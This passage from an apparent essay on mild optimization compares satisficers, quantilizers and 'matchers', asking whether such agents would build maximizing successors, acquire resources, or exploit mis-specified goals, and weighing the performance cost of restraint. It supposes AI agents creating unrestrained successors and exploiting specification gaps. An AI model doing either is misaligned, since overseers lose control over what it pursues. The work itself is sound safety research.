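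*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* favors a different measure of power, based on how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Averaged over the six orders of utilities in Pac-Man, going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 8.3. The dissertation also suggests a remedy, attainable utility preservation, that doesn't depend on how the designer states the main goal. The agent loses reward when it changes its ability to complete other tasks, even randomly chosen ones. This method produced conservative behavior in small grid worlds and larger simulated environments. A designer could add a similar penalty to a matcher or a maximizer.

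### Whether a matcher would build a maximizer

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that satisficers may choose to become maximizers. A satisficer accepts any option that meets its standard, and handing its task to a maximizer will often meet it. If the standard is hard to reach, this may be the most reliable way to reach it. The satisficer's goal gives it no reason to avoid the change, much as a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

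A matcher is different because overshooting increases its risk. Suppose C puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. A successor with the evidence objective would produce A every time, with a risk of 0.105 nats, while one that matched C would have a risk of zero. The agent therefore prefers to build a matcher and would give up as much as 0.105 nats to do so.

The protection is weak if the agent can't do well on its own. When it can achieve A only half the time, its risk is 0.511, and handing over to the maximizer lowers that risk. The agent would hand over whenever its own chance of A was below about 74 percent and it had no better successor to build. Sharper preferences remove most of the maximizer's remaining risk. If C puts 0.999999 on A, that risk is one millionth of a nat, and the slightest advantage in speed or reliability would be enough for the agent to choose the maximizer.

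The successor's objective also matters. A thermostat with preferences centered on 37 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 would never knowingly build a machine that produced as much heat as possible, because 45 degrees scores 128 nats below 37. An expected utility maximizer with the same set point would also refuse, so the refusal isn't specific to matching. Either agent might still build a far more capable machine to hold the temperature at its target. The matcher's machine would aim for a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and could gather sensors and fuel until it achieved that.

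### What restraint would cost

Even if such designs are safer, developers may not accept weaker performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers satisficers and quantilizers as protection against specification gaming, where a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. Both rest on the idea that exploits are harder to find than the intended behavior, so an agent that searches less thoroughly should miss them. The report objects that this restricts planning and execution equally on all tasks, including those with a sound reward. It therefore expects a significant loss of performance and doesn't expect the protection to be worth that loss.

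The quantilizer that clears weeds illustrates the complaint. Its utility averages 7, whereas using the flame weeder every time would average 8. It gives up this utility in every garden, including those where nobody would ever start a fire.

The judgment is an expectation, not a measurement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that nobody has tested most methods of this type in frontier systems. It names one exception, which trains a system on short-term results and an overseer's approval of its plans. This method limits how far ahead the system optimizes, but it also reduces its performance.

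Defenders can reply that a threshold need not apply to everything an agent does. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) applies one to a safety score but not to task performance. The researchers had a reasoning model generate 20 answers to each prompt and scored them with a separate safety model. The share of safe answers rose steeply as scores approached the threshold, then leveled off at about 90 percent, so higher scores added little safety. They report that their method, which requires only that the score stay above the threshold, made the model safer without reducing its reasoning performance. But the model still maximizes task performance, so this result supports limiting one quantity rather than weakening the optimizer as a whole.

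Another reply is that accepting a good enough result can save computation. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) studies two-player games with finitely many states, in which later penalties count for less. Its method for finding a strategy that meets a penalty threshold takes time proportional to the number of states and moves, provided the discount factor is a whole number. In tests, it was faster and more reliable than a standard method for finding the best strategy. However, these games have known rules, and the saving doesn't make up for a worse result if a developer wants the best one and has the computing power to find it.

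Some tasks offer little reward for exceeding a target. Someone who asks for ten pieces of fruit loses nothing if the agent stops at ten, and heating a room past the set point has no benefit. On such tasks, an aspiration can limit the agent with almost no loss. In drug discovery or competition between companies, however, a better result usually has value. Developers would have the strongest reason to abandon the limit where an agent could gain most from additional resources.

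DeepMind's objection applies only partly to a matcher, because a matcher can plan as thoroughly as any maximizer and differs only in its target. But that thoroughness also removes the protection that a weaker search was supposed to give. If an exploit produces the outcomes that C describes, a thorough matcher will find it, and nothing in its score favors the method the designer intended.
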